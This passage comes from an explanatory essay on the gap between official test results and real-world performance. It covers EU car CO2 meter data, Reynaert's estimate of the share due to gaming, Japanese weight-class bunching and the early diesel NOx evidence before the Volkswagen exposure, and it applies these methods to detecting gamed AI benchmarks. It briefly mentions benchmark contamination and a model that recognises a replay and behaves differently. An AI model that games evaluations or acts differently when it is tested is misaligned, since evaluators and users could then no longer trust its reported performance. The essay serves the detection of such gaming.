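|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by registrations | 17.7% | 18.3% | 19.2% |
| Unweighted | 18.5% | 18.9 to 19.0% | 22.5 to 22.9% |

The gap grew by 1.5 points in two years with weighting and by at least four without it. (The unweighted figures are ranges because one can either average the gaps of individual cars or compare total road emissions with total official emissions. This makes little difference.)

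The weighted figures are more believable. The first meter readings for 2021 cars also came out high. In March 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented a preliminary gap of about 22% for them, based on some 608,000 cars, but diesels were overrepresented and some brands were missing. The figure is now about 18%, with several million cars from that year in the sample. Comparing the first readings of new cars with the more complete readings of old ones may therefore suggest that the gap is growing when only the sample has changed.

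However, weighting by model can't correct for who drives the cars. A sample can match the fleet on official emissions and still give a misleading gap. Díaz and colleagues consider the sample representative because its average official emissions nearly match those of all new cars. But for 2023 the two averages differed by only 2 grams per kilometre even before weighting, and weighting still moved the gap by more than three points.

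The trend can already be tested again, because the European Environment Agency has since released data on 9.03 million cars registered from 2021 to 2024, with readings from 58 manufacturers and from 22 member states.

### Why drivers' logs show a smaller gap

Díaz and colleagues are unsure why the meters show a gap of 18% to 19% while the logs show only 11% to 12%, but they think ownership is probably important. Companies register around 60% of new cars in Europe, but few of the cars in the logs.

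The mix of private and company cars could explain most of the difference, by a rough calculation. If the gap is 12% for private cars and 20% for company cars, a fleet with 60% company cars averages 16.8%. Geography may explain some of the rest, because the preliminary meter data showed a gap about two points smaller in Germany than in the EU as a whole. Together, these effects would account for nearly all of the difference in 2023. But the eight-point difference between company and private cars comes from the old NEDC test, so the close fit may be partly luck. People who log every tank of fuel may also drive more economically than those who don't.

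The larger gap that Dornoff and colleagues had found in the logs for 2022 cars, 14.1%, came from only about 2,700 cars, but a change in the conversion of litres to CO2 can account for most of the later drop. Drivers log litres, whereas the official value is in grams of CO2. In 2024 the ICCT counted 23.4 grams per kilometre for every litre of petrol used per 100 km, and 26.8 for diesel. In 2026 it used the European Commission's factors, 22.78 and 26.31. For a petrol car with the old average gap, the new one is

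1.141 × 22.78 / 23.4 − 1 = 0.111, or 11.1%

For a diesel it is 12.0%. Neither car burns any less fuel than before.

The new factors don't explain everything. They should also have lowered the gap for 2018 cars from 7.7% to about 5%, but Díaz and colleagues still put it at about 8%, so something else in the data or the processing must have raised it. Growth between 2018 and 2022 has therefore shrunk from 6.4 points in the earlier report to three or four in the later one. (The ICCT's first estimate for 2018 cars, from 2020, was 14%. It was based on 526 cars.)

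### Different levels, same direction

The gap grew by about 1.5 points between 2021 and 2023 in both sources, so the growth is less likely to come from a quirk of one source. Expensive cars reporting early, for example, could not affect the drivers' logs. Chance is also unlikely to explain the growth. If individual cars' gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two years with 4,000 to 5,000 logged cars each has a standard error of about 0.4 points, or somewhat more after weighting.

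However, the two sources are not fully independent. Díaz and colleagues compared both with the same official values and used the same conversion factors and limits for implausible emissions, so a mistake in any of these would affect both. Agreement on the direction of the gap also doesn't establish its true size, and it is not evidence about the cause.

The sources agree much less about individual manufacturers. In the logs for 2022 cars, BMW had one of the smallest gaps among nine large makes, at 12%, and Hyundai had one of the largest, at 20%. In the meter data for 2021 to 2023, BMW had one of the largest gaps, at 23%, and Hyundai was below average in both years with enough data. Part of this disagreement may be because BMW's company drivers seldom appear in the logs, and part may be because the logs cover few cars per make. An investigator deciding which manufacturer to examine would choose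 differently depending on the source.

The meters also showed Fiat's gap growing by six points between 2021 and 2022, while other makes' gaps changed by only one or two. This could be a reason to retest some Fiats, but only after checking that the sample included the same models in both years.

Sources that give different levels become a serious problem when someone joins them into one series. Díaz and colleagues estimate that from 2018 to 2023, official emissions of new cars, excluding zero-emission ones, fell by 16% and road emissions by only 1%. But they derived road emissions mainly from the logs up to 2020 and from the meters after that. The meters show a gap between official and road emissions that is 5 to 7 points larger, so the switch alone would make road emissions appear to rise by about 5%. If the logs were already that far below the fleet average in 2018, road emissions fell by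 about 6% rather than 1%, which is still much less than the fall in official emissions.

### How far to trust the meters

During type approval, a manufacturer has to show that a car's fuel meter reads within 5% of the laboratory measurement. *Coming back to reality* (Dornoff and Zacharof, 2022) found that the rules at the time set no accuracy limit for distance or for driving on the road. It also reports tests of an Audi, a BMW and a Mercedes. In the laboratory, the Audi's meter read 1.3% too low on average, the Mercedes's 0.9% too low and the BMW's 4.7% too high. The BMW's meter also read about 4% too high on the road.

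Such errors matter because they apply to all the fuel a car burns, not just to the excess over the official value. If a car uses 18% more fuel than its official value, a meter that reads 4.7% too high will show a gap of 23.5%. One that reads 5% too low will show 12.1%, which hides a third of the gap. Three cars are too few to show how common large errors are, but Dornoff and Zacharof thought manufacturers could largely eliminate large ones through better calibration. They recommended a limit of about 3 to 4% for fuel readings on the road, and a tighter one for distance.

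A constant error in the meter changes the level of the gap but not its trend. The error may not stay constant, though, if regulators start to penalise a growing gap. The manufacturer supplies the meter, and its cars look better when the meter reads slightly low, so it could game the meter as well as the test.

Readings can also be missing because workshops and inspectors may collect the data only if the owner consents. If the owners who refuse drive differently from those who agree, weighting the data by vehicle model will not correct for the difference.

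Wireless reporting should fill many of the gaps in coverage. Under Euro 7, the EU's new emission standard, car models introduced from 29 November 2026 must send their meter readings to the manufacturer wirelessly. Díaz and colleagues expect readings to arrive sooner and more often from 2027. Battery-electric cars are exempt during the first stage. For a few years, some new cars will report automatically while others still wait for a workshop visit, and this change in coverage could be mistaken for a change in the gap between test and field performance.

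### Correcting the official results

*Regulation (EU) 2019/631* requires national authorities to check whether cars in use match their official values and to look for anything that artificially improves a car's test results. They can use the meter data as part of their evidence. If they find a problem, they must correct the official value.

A more ambitious plan would adjust each manufacturer's official average when its gap grows. The regulation gives the European Commission until 31 December 2026 to assess whether this is feasible and publish a method for doing it from 2030, but does not commit the EU to adopting the method.

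Dornoff and colleagues proposed such a mechanism in 2024 and illustrated it with one manufacturer's petrol cars. Their gap is 12% in 2021 and 2022, which serves as the baseline, then 16% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. The official average is 100 grams per kilometre in 2023 and 80 in 2027. The correction for 2027 has three steps:

1. Estimate emissions on the road from the average gap in 2023 and 2024, which is 18%. This gives 80 × 1.18, or 94.4 grams.
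2. Add the excess from 2023. It was 100 × (1.16 − 1.12), or 4 grams per car, for 95,000 cars. Spread over the 100,000 cars registered in 2027, it comes to 3.8 grams.
3. Divide the total by the baseline, which gives (94.4 + 3.8) / 1.12, or 87.7 grams.

The manufacturer's official average of 80 grams would therefore count as 87.7. The manufacturer would have to lower its official average to about 73 grams to be credited with 80.

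Nobody would have to establish why the gap grew, which is the hardest question about gaming. But a manufacturer would also pay if the gap grew only because its customers started driving faster. And because the baseline is the gap in 2021 and 2022, gaming that had already widened the gap by then would go unpunished unless it got worse.

Small measurement errors would be expensive. In this example, each extra percentage point in the estimated gap adds about 0.7 grams to the corrected average. At €95 per gram, that would cost a manufacturer already at its limit about €68 per car. The choice between weighted and unweighted figures changed the gap for 2023 cars by more than three points, which could be worth over €200 per car.

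The mechanism has attracted little attention in the negotiations to revise the regulation. In a progress report of 15 June 2026, the Council of the European Union listed the emission targets and new flexibilities for manufacturers as the main disputes and did not mention the correction.

Since then, the Commission has moved to delay a different correction. A lower utility factor for plug-in hybrids was due to take effect on 29 November 2026, but the day before, the Commission proposed keeping the old one until 2030 (Potter, *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*). The delay would apply to cars with an electric range of at least 80 km (Business Quarter, *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes*, 2026). A committee of member states is to vote on 8 December (LeRaffl, *Good on Paper*, 2026). Doubts about measurement can hardly be the reason for the delay. Transport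 & Environment puts the gap between official and real-world emissions at 500% for cars registered in 2024 (*Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*), and no meter error or weighting could account for a gap that large.

### Requirements for any product

The test result and the field result need a common unit, and the conversion between them has to stay the same over time. For cars, this means settling how much CO2 a litre of fuel produces. A common unit is harder to find when a product's test counts solved tasks and its field records count satisfied customers, because the difference between those two numbers has no clear meaning.

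Each field record also has to refer to a fixed product. A car's identification number links its meter reading to its own official value. Spritmonitor.de has no such link, so Díaz and colleagues matched its cars by make, model, year, fuel type and engine power. This matching can give a manual and an automatic version the same average official value, even if their own official values differ. For software that changes after release, the record has to include the exact version as well as the product name.

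Analysts need to know the data's coverage separately for each product and period. The meter data include 7.8 million cars, about 30% of those registered in the three years, but the share for the latest year is less than half that. An analyst who doesn't know which products are missing can't tell a change in performance from a change in the sample.

Finally, someone with no stake in the result should keep a second set of records. Government inspectors can catch a manufacturer that reports only its better results by reading the fuel meters themselves. But their readings come from the same meters as the manufacturer's, so detecting a meter that reads low requires measuring the fuel independently.

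## Can gaming be separated from the other causes?

Suppose good field records show that the gap between cars' test results and their performance on the road has grown from 10% to 35%. Part of the growth may come from gaming the test, part from new equipment and part from the way people drive. A regulator who wants to act needs at least a rough estimate of each share. Researchers have estimated these shares in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption they can't fully check.

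### Adding up the causes

One approach is to list everything that could make a car burn more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, estimate the size of each effect and combine them. The consultancy Element Energy and the ICCT did this using published measurements and the opinions of emissions-testing experts. Tietge and colleagues summarised the result in 2015.

| Cause | Share of the gap in 2014 | Role in 2002 |
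|---|---|---|
| Coast-down test: tyres, track, preparation of the car | about a quarter | hardly any |
| Laboratory test: tolerances, battery charge, driving technique, unrealistic conditions | more than half | already present |
| Technology that saves more in the test than on the road | about a tenth | negligible |
| Air conditioning, other equipment and driving style | about a tenth | already present |

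Together the causes added up to a gap of about 10% in 2002 and 35% in 2014, the latter very close to the 36% in private drivers' records. The ICCT already knew the total it was trying to explain, so this agreement is less impressive than it looks.

The shares describe the gap's size in 2014, but they can also be used to estimate its growth since 2002. A quarter of 35% is about 9 points, nearly all of it new since 2002. The laboratory test accounts for about 19 points, of which roughly 6 to 10 must already have existed in 2002, so it added between 9 and 13. Together, by this estimate, the two kinds of testing contributed 18 to 22 of the 25 points of growth. All of that is due to gaming only if the unrealistic conditions, such as a laboratory kept at 20 to 30 °C, distorted the results no more in 2014 than in 2002.

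Other engineers divided the gap differently. TNO attributed only about a quarter of it to optimised testing and another quarter to technology suited to the NEDC, a category with a one-tenth share in the table. For a typical 2015 car, Fontaras and colleagues attributed 18 of the 48 grams, or 38%, to loose rules and tolerances. Some of the disagreement is about categories. An engine tuned to the speeds of the test schedule could count as technology or as a test trick, and the choice changes each category's share.

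The causes also interact. Element Energy and the ICCT multiplied the effects instead of adding them, so one cause that raises consumption by 10% and another that raises it by 20% together create a gap of 32% (1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32). Removing the second cause would shrink the gap by 22 points, although alone it would create a gap of only 20. With a dozen causes, the share of each depends partly on the order of removal. TNO also stresses that many factors interact and vary widely.

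A breakdown of the causes can at least be used to make predictions. This one implied a gap of 49% in 2020 if Europe had kept the NEDC, and 23% in 2020 and 31% in 2025 under the WLTP. Readings from on-board meters don't settle much about whether those predictions were right. They show a gap of 18% to 19% for cars from 2021 to 2023 excluding plug-in hybrids and 47% including them, while the forecast included some plug-in hybrids but assumed that they would make up only 8% of the market in 2020.

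### Comparing progress on paper with progress on the road

Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, started from what manufacturers could do about the CO2 standard. They could change their prices to sell more small cars, design smaller cars, fit better technology, or game the test. Reynaert used sales data for 1998 to 2011 from seven countries that make up about 90% of the EU market, and estimated

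log(emissions) = year effect + trade-offs × log(power, weight and size) + random error

The trade-offs measure how much more a car emits if it is heavier, larger or more powerful. The year effect then shows how official emissions changed for cars that were otherwise alike.

This ruled out the first two responses. Reynaert calculated what average emissions would have been if the year effect had stayed at its 2007 level and only the mix of cars had changed. That average was 152 grams per kilometre in both 2007 and 2011, while the official average fell from 151 to 130. All these figures include an adjustment for the weight-based target. Europeans had not switched to smaller or less powerful cars, so the whole fall came from lower official emissions for similar cars.

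To separate the effect of technology from that of gaming, Reynaert repeated the calculation with Dutch fuel-card measurements of road emissions, which were available for a smaller set of cars. After 2007, official emissions of comparable cars improved by 2.6 percentage points a year more than before, but road emissions improved by only 0.8 points a year more. Since 0.8 / 2.6 is 31%, Reynaert concluded that about 30% of the extra improvement came from real technology and 70% from gaming.

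The estimates have standard errors of 0.9 and 0.3 points. If these errors are independent, the share of real technology could easily be 15% or 45%.

A bigger difficulty is that Reynaert counts every improvement that does not reach the road as gaming. If a stop-start system saves 10% in the laboratory and 4% on the road, the calculation counts four tenths of the saving as technology and six tenths as gaming, even if the manufacturer tested the car honestly. New equipment that burns fuel only on the road also adds to the gaming share. The 70% therefore measures how much of the extra progress was missing on the road, and the share due to deliberate manipulation is probably smaller.

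Reynaert also builds an economic model of the whole car market, in which manufacturers choose between changing prices, adopting technology and gaming. The cost of gaming is largely legal risk and damage to a firm's reputation, which are hard to observe, so Reynaert puts the 30/70 split into the model as an assumption. The model therefore doesn't provide a second estimate of gaming. It is more useful for comparing policies. It implies that the standard cut actual emissions by 5% instead of the intended 18%, and that a target that made no allowance for heavier cars would have cut them by 11%.

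Estimates of how much official progress was real vary widely. Zemo Partnership's *TNO report says that CO2 reductions are overstated due to test-cycle 'flexibilities'* (2013) describes an earlier study for the European Commission, which found that up to a third of the CO2 reductions over the previous decade might be illusory. TNO (2023) found that on-road values changed only half as much as official values. These figures cover different periods and countries, so they don't contradict Reynaert's, but the 70% figure shouldn't be treated as a constant for the car industry.

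### Looking just past a threshold

Japan sets its fuel-economy requirements by weight class, so the requirement drops suddenly where a heavier class begins. *Unintended Consequences of Japan's Eco-Car Policies* (Okajima, Okajima and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the 2010 standards. A 700 kg car had to travel about 21.2 km per litre, but a 710 kg car needed only 18.8. Ten extra kilograms reduce a car's test result by about 0.1 to 0.2 km per litre, so a manufacturer could add some insulation or a minor piece of equipment and face a requirement that was 2.4 km per litre lower. Buyers received a tax reduction on cars that beat the standard by a large enough margin.

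If manufacturers ignored the steps, the number of cars would change smoothly from one weight to the next. Economists estimate this smooth curve from weights far from any step, then look for more cars than it predicts just past each step, a pattern called *bunching*. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, estimated that manufacturers had made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier in response to the rules, by 110 kg on average. Sallee and Slemrod (2010) found a similar pattern in the United States and Canada, where manufacturers adjusted fuel-economy ratings so that cars only just qualified for better treatment.

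Bunching, a surplus of cars at exactly the weight where a rule becomes easier, is good evidence of intent because changes in traffic or weather wouldn't produce it. But the weight added to cars in Japan need not create a gap between laboratory and road performance, since the car is heavier and burns a little more fuel in both. A regulator who watched only the gap would miss this manipulation.

Tanaka (2020), in *When tax incentives drive illicit behavior*, makes a more relevant comparison, between gaps on either side of a threshold. According to Okajima and colleagues, the gap between published and real-world fuel economy rose by about 6% at the point where a car qualifies for the tax reduction. Hills and air conditioning can't easily explain this jump, because they affect cars on both sides of the threshold.

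This comparison assumes that the cars just above and just below the threshold are otherwise alike, but manufacturers choose which cars to push across it and may pick popular models whose buyers drive differently. The method also detects only the additional gaming near a threshold. A manufacturer that made all its cars' test results look better by the same amount, as Mitsubishi may have done with its decades of false coast-down results, would produce no jump at the threshold.

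AI benchmarks rarely have official pass marks, so there is little to examine. If a large buyer accepted only models that scored at least 80%, unusually many scores of 80% and 81% and unusually few of 78% and 79% would be suspicious. But a few dozen models would hardly be enough to draw a smooth curve, whereas Japan's standards covered an entire car market for decades.

### Changing the car or the test

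Researchers can also examine the jump in the gap after a redesign. In *Real-world fuel consumption of popular European passenger car models*, Tietge, Mock and colleagues (2015) followed 20 models that made up about 40% of German registrations. After Volkswagen introduced a new Passat in 2010, the model's official consumption fell by 1.0 litre per 100 km, but its road consumption hardly changed.

Between 2009 and 2014, the Opel Astra's official consumption fell by 16.6% while its road consumption rose by 1.0%. Over the same period, the official figure for Peugeot's 206, 207 and 208 fell by 20.5% and the road figure by 18.8%. Both makers faced the same loose test, the NEDC, yet nearly all of Peugeot's official improvement apparently carried over to the road, so the test alone did not force the gap to grow. The Peugeot estimate is shaky, since in one year it depends on only 13 logged cars. A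 redesign also brings new equipment and perhaps different buyers, so these comparisons are better evidence of when the gap changed than of why.

The replacement of the NEDC is a cleaner experiment because it changed neither the cars nor the drivers. Dornoff and colleagues found a gap for 2018 cars of 32.7% under the NEDC and 7.7% under the WLTP, which implies that the official value rose by about 23% for much the same cars (1.327 / 1.077 = 1.23). At least 25 points of the old gap therefore came from the test, in the sense that changing the test removed them.

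Audi's results support the same conclusion. Its gap was consistently above average under the NEDC and below average under the WLTP. If the gap had been large because Audi's customers drove fast, it should have stayed above average under the WLTP. The gap for diesels also stopped being unusually large.

However, the WLTP closed loopholes and became more realistic at the same time. TNO mentions its higher speeds, heavier test cars and stricter tyre rules. The higher speeds make the test more like motorway driving, which removes a mismatch unrelated to gaming. The tyre rules also stop some tricks. A drop of 25 points can't show how much each change contributed.

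The drop was also larger than Fontaras and colleagues had predicted. They expected a new test to close about half the gap, but in the drivers' logs it closed three quarters. One reason may be that some manufacturers gamed the new test in the opposite direction. Their later CO2 targets would depend on their first WLTP results, so a high starting value could lead to an easier target. In July 2018 the European Commission reported that manufacturers were declaring WLTP values that averaged 4.5% above the measured ones.

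This makes the gap's later growth harder to interpret. If all the official values for 2018 were 4.5% too high, the true gap that year was 12.5% (1.077 × 1.045 − 1), not 7.7%. Most of the rise to the 14.1% that Dornoff and colleagues first reported for 2022 would have come from manufacturers no longer inflating their figures. With the ICCT's revised figures, about 8% in 2018 and 11% to 12% in 2022, that change could explain the entire rise.

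It is less likely to explain growth in the gap after the WLTP had fully taken over. Government of the Netherlands' *Real world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (2025) reports that the gap for petrol and diesel cars in Dutch fuel-card data has been increasing again since 2022. Manufacturers may be learning the new test as they learned the old one. But electric cars' energy use has also risen on the road while their official energy use has fallen. The CO2 standard counts every electric car as zero, so it doesn't reward a lower energy figure, though manufacturers may still want one because it allows a longer advertised range. Some of the new growth may therefore have causes unconnected with the CO2 rules.

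### The second exam

In schools, researchers can compare test results from the same population when only the reward differs. In the 1990s, the US state of Kentucky rewarded schools with cash or sanctioned them according to their pupils' results on a state exam. A sample of Kentucky pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with no consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. If pupils had learned more mathematics, their results should have improved on both tests.

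Koretz and Barron (1998) made this comparison in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. The gains are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread, which puts the two exams on a common scale.

| Subject and period | Gain on the state exam | Gain on the national assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, fourth grade, 1992–1994 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
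| Mathematics, fourth grade, 1992–1996 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics, eighth grade, 1992–1996 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

If the national assessment measured the true improvement, about 72% of the fourth-grade gain in mathematics and all of the gain in reading were *score inflation*, a rise in scores without a matching rise in knowledge. Scores can inflate without cheating. A teacher who spends March on question types common on the state exam can raise scores on that exam without teaching pupils much that they could use on another.

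The method compares gains, so constant differences between the exams cancel out. For example, pupils probably try less hard on a test that doesn't count, but this lowers their national results in both years, so it doesn't affect the gain. Changes in effort would not cancel out. The main assumption is that both exams cover the same knowledge. If Kentucky started teaching more statistics and only the state exam tested it, the method would wrongly count pupils' real progress as inflation.

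An earlier experiment, described in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), avoided part of this problem. A school district replaced one commercial mathematics test with another, and third-graders' results fell by about half a school year. Within four years they had returned to the old level. The researchers then gave the abandoned test to a sample of pupils, who did about half a school year worse than pupils had when the district still used it. Third-graders in the district had apparently become better at the new test and worse at the old one. The equivalent for the WLTP would be to run today's cars through the NEDC again, with testers who did not stand to gain from a low result.

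AI evaluators can use the school method more easily than car regulators can, because they can run the same model on both tests on the same day. Ho and colleagues used a version of this method when they compared reported and unreported benchmarks, but their nineteen benchmarks were too few to detect moderate inflation.

### Four measurements for an AI model

A second exam separates the official score from a fresh score, but customers care about live use. With two measurements in between, an evaluator can divide the whole distance:

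- S is the official score.
- M is the score on a fresh test of the same kind, with new questions in the same format and of the same difficulty.
- R is the score on a replay of field tasks, a random sample of real users' tasks that the evaluator runs again under controlled conditions.
- F is the success rate in live use.

The gap is then

S − F = (S − M) + (M − R) + (R − F)

M and R cancel on the right-hand side, so the three terms always add up to the total. The following example uses invented figures for two versions of a model, with scores in percent and differences in percentage points.

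| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official score (S) | 80 | 88 | +8 |
| Fresh test (M) | 74 | 76 | +2 |
| Replayed field tasks (R) | 62 | 66 | +4 |
| Live success (F) | 55 | 58 | +3 |
| S − M | 6 | 12 | +6 |
| M − R | 12 | 10 | −2 |
| R − F | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| Total gap (S − F) | 25 | 30 | +5 |

The total gap grew from 25 points to 30, which could easily be due to harder tasks or a new group of users. But the difference between the official and fresh test scores doubled, and neither users nor their tasks affect that difference. The new version improved by 8 points on the questions its developer could see and by only 2 on similar questions the developer could not see. The total gap grew by less than the difference between the tests because the mismatch between test tasks and field tasks shrank at the same time.

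Contamination, overfitting to particular questions, and publishing only the best of many runs should all increase S − M. It can also grow for innocent reasons. The fresh questions may be harder, as in the ImageNet replication, or the official benchmark may have dropped some broken tasks between versions. If the fresh test in the example was 4 points too hard for the new version, M should have been 80, making S − M 8 instead of 12 and M − R 14 instead of 10. The total would still be 30, so adding up the terms can't reveal the mistake.

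Evaluators can avoid much of this by running the old version again on the same new questions. They also need many questions. With 500 independent questions in each test, the six-point growth in S − M has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so chance could produce it fairly often. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is 1.8 points. Giving both versions the same questions reduces it further, because some of the random variation is common to both.

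M − R mainly measures task mismatch, but gaming can increase it too. Training on practice tasks that resemble the benchmark raises both S and M. If that training does little for real tasks, M − R grows, and an evaluator might mistake the inflation for a genuine difference between tests and work. M − R also depends on which field tasks evaluators can replay. A short request with a clear answer is easier to store and score than a week of work on a company's private systems, so the replayed tasks may be easier than field tasks as a whole, which would raise R and shrink M − R. A stricter scoring rule for the replay would lower R and widen the difference.

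R − F includes the effects of everything that happens only in live use. Users leave out information, change their minds, lose their connection or give up early. They also correct the model's mistakes, which can raise live success above replay success and make the term negative. If R counts passed tests and F counts satisfied users, part of the term comes from the difference between those two definitions of success. The term would also be affected if the model recognised a replay and behaved differently.

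A rise in S − M is a better sign of gaming than a rise in the total, but S − M can stay steady even when a developer has trained on look-alike tasks. Comparing developers on the same fresh test helps, because a test that is too hard should lower most models' results. A developer with a much larger rise than the others would deserve an audit.

### What an alarm is worth

An evaluator could set an alarm to go off whenever a gap, or one of its terms, grows by more than some limit. The alarm is weaker evidence of gaming if honest developers often set it off. The following rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones for AI.

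Suppose that 20 of 100 developers game a benchmark, and that the alarm goes off for 80% of them and for 30% of the honest ones. That makes 16 correct alarms and 24 false ones, so

chance of gaming after an alarm = 16 / (16 + 24) = 40%

The alarm raises the probability of gaming from 20% to 40%, so the developer is still more likely to be honest than not. A 40% chance is a good reason to pay for a fresh set of questions, but not to accuse the developer publicly.

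If better measurements cut the false alarms from 30% to 10%, only 8 honest developers set off the alarm, and the chance that a flagged developer is gaming rises to 16 / 24, or 67%. Catching every gamer but leaving false alarms at 30% would raise it only to 20 / 44, or 45%. Splitting the gap is useful in practice because it should reduce false alarms. Whenever users move to harder tasks, an alarm on the total gap goes off, but an alarm on S − M should not.

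If only 5 in 100 developers game the benchmark, even the better alarm correctly flags 4 developers and falsely flags 9.5 on average, so the chance that a flagged developer gamed the benchmark falls to about 30%.

An evaluator can do better by following the first alarm with a separate check. Of the 40 developers the alarm flagged, 16 were gaming and 24 were honest. A second check that catches 80% of gamers and wrongly flags 10% of honest developers would flag about 12.8 of the gamers and 2.4 of the honest developers, raising the chance that a flagged developer is gaming from 40% to 84%. This calculation works only if the two checks go wrong for different reasons. If the first alarm went off because the fresh questions were too hard, repeating it with the same questions will give the same false result. Probing the model for memorised answers to the official questions would avoid that error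 because it doesn't use the fresh questions.

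## Does the warning come early, and does it work when a system recognises the test?

Counting false alarms doesn't measure how early a warning comes. Diesel cars provide some evidence on this. They emit far more nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm people's health, than petrol cars. For years, European diesels met the legal NOx limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. A parliamentary inquiry later established who had known this and when.

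The law sets a maximum for NOx, so researchers usually express the gap as a multiple of that limit. A car that emits 400 milligrams per kilometre on the road when the limit is 80 is at five times the limit.

### The first evidence

Some of the earliest evidence came from roadside instruments that measure each passing car's exhaust with a beam across the road. One team returned to a site near Zurich every year from 2000 to 2012, in the same season and with almost identical equipment. Chen and Borken-Kleefeld (2014), in *Real-driving emissions from cars and light commercial vehicles*, found that newer diesels emitted more NOx than older ones, even though emission limits had become stricter.

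A British study appeared sooner. The government wanted to know why air pollution had not fallen as forecast. *Trends in NOx and NO2 emissions and ambient measurements in the UK* (Carslaw, Beevers and colleagues, 2011) analysed roadside readings from about 72,000 vehicles and found that diesel cars and vans emitted roughly as much NOx as they had 20 years earlier. The official inventory showed NOx from diesel vehicles in British towns falling by 24% between 2002 and 2009. Using the roadside readings instead of the inventory's assumptions, the researchers estimated that it had risen by 18%, partly because there were more diesels on the road.

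Neither study pointed to cheating. Chen and Borken-Kleefeld mostly blamed the difference between real driving and the official test. Newer British diesels emitted up to twice as much as older ones when the engine was working hard, and Carslaw and colleagues thought turbochargers might be the reason.

The European Commission's own research centre measured emissions more directly, by driving diesel and petrol cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board from March 2007 to April 2010. *Mobile Measurement of Pollutant Emissions and Fuel Consumption of Road Vehicles* (Rubino, Bonnel and colleagues, 2007) reported on the early work in December 2007. Over the whole programme, the diesels' NOx emissions averaged two to four times the limit and reached up to 14 times the limit on single stretches of a trip. The centre presented these results to governments and manufacturers in November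 2010 and published them early in 2011.

The gap then grew, partly because of the ratio effect, as diesel cars' emissions on the road stayed about the same for 15 years while the limit fell, most recently from 180 milligrams per kilometre to 80.

### Who knew, and why years passed

The European Parliament set up its inquiry in December 2015. In *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*, Gieseke and Gerbrandy (2017) concluded that the Commission, national authorities and many others had known of the gap since at least 2004 or 2005. The first warning therefore came about ten years before Volkswagen was exposed.

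Lawmakers had reasons to wait, though not all were equally good. When they wrote new limits in 2007, their priority was reducing soot, which causes cancer. They kept the old laboratory test and told the Commission to revise it if it no longer matched real driving. Portable instruments for measuring car emissions were then new and not very accurate. The research centre considered them good enough for regulation by November 2010, but on-road tests did not become compulsory until 2017.

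Much of that delay was political. The Commission set up a working group in January 2011 and expected it to choose a test method by February 2012, but the group took a year longer. More than half of the participants came from the car industry, and they kept reopening settled questions. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Commission and many governments also wanted to spare the industry new costs. In March 2015 several governments prevented a majority for the first set of rules, which postponed the vote by two months. The final rules at first let new models emit 2.1 times the limit on the road.

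Some officials protested, including Denmark's environment minister, who wrote to two commissioners in January 2013 that the timetable was "unacceptable" because Danish cities could not meet their air-quality targets while diesels emitted so much. The commissioners replied that the new test would apply by 2017 or 2018, which left people breathing the exhaust in the meantime. According to the inquiry's evidence, air that broke the EU's standards for nitrogen dioxide contributed to about 72,000 premature deaths in 2012.

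Gieseke and Gerbrandy found that no EU or national body searched for illegal software before September 2015, and that national authorities used only the NEDC to approve cars. Yet there was at least one strong hint in April 2012, when the research centre tested a diesel that met the NOx limit only between 20 and 30 °C, the temperature range of the official test. A Commission official replied by e-mail that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating". No one followed it up, and the head of the department later told the inquiry that nobody had informed him.

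The centre's reports identified the cars it tested only by letter, but after the scandal its *JRC 2011 and 2013 studies on methodologies to measure light-duty vehicle emissions* disclosed the models. Three of the nine diesels were Volkswagens: a Multivan, a Golf and a Passat. It is unclear whether any of them carried the illegal software. The researchers had chosen cars largely by what they could rent, because they were testing whether portable instruments worked, not whether manufacturers obeyed the law. They thought the high readings could be explained by less careful engine tuning outside the test conditions.

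As a warning about pollution, the gap was early and right. But nobody in Europe read it as a warning about fraud.

### Three cars in California

The study that exposed Volkswagen was small. In November 2012 the instrument maker Horiba contacted researchers at West Virginia University about an ICCT plan to test European diesels sold in the United States. The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to a conference presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

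The ICCT had good reason to choose the United States, where the NOx limit was about 43 milligrams per kilometre, roughly half the newest European limit, so manufacturers had to fit better equipment. Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three cars over five routes, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). A Californian state laboratory also ran the official test on two of the cars.

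| Car | Main NOx control | On the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trap that stores NOx | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | Urea injected into the exhaust | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| C | Urea injected into the exhaust | At or below the limit, but about 10 times on the mountain road | No test |

Cars A and B passed in the laboratory but failed badly on the road. Poor maintenance was an unlikely cause, because the researchers had checked all three cars for fault codes. Cold engines couldn't explain it either. Diesels usually emit more NOx just after a cold start, but the official test includes a cold start and the road tests began with the engine warm. Car C, from another manufacturer, showed that a diesel could meet the limit in most ordinary driving.

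The measured emissions depended on the route. The researchers also drove car B nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. A tester who drove only on a flat motorway with the cruise control on might have concluded that the car was clean.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone and warned against generalising from three cars. Their report identified the cars by letter instead of brand, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that cars A and B were Volkswagens.

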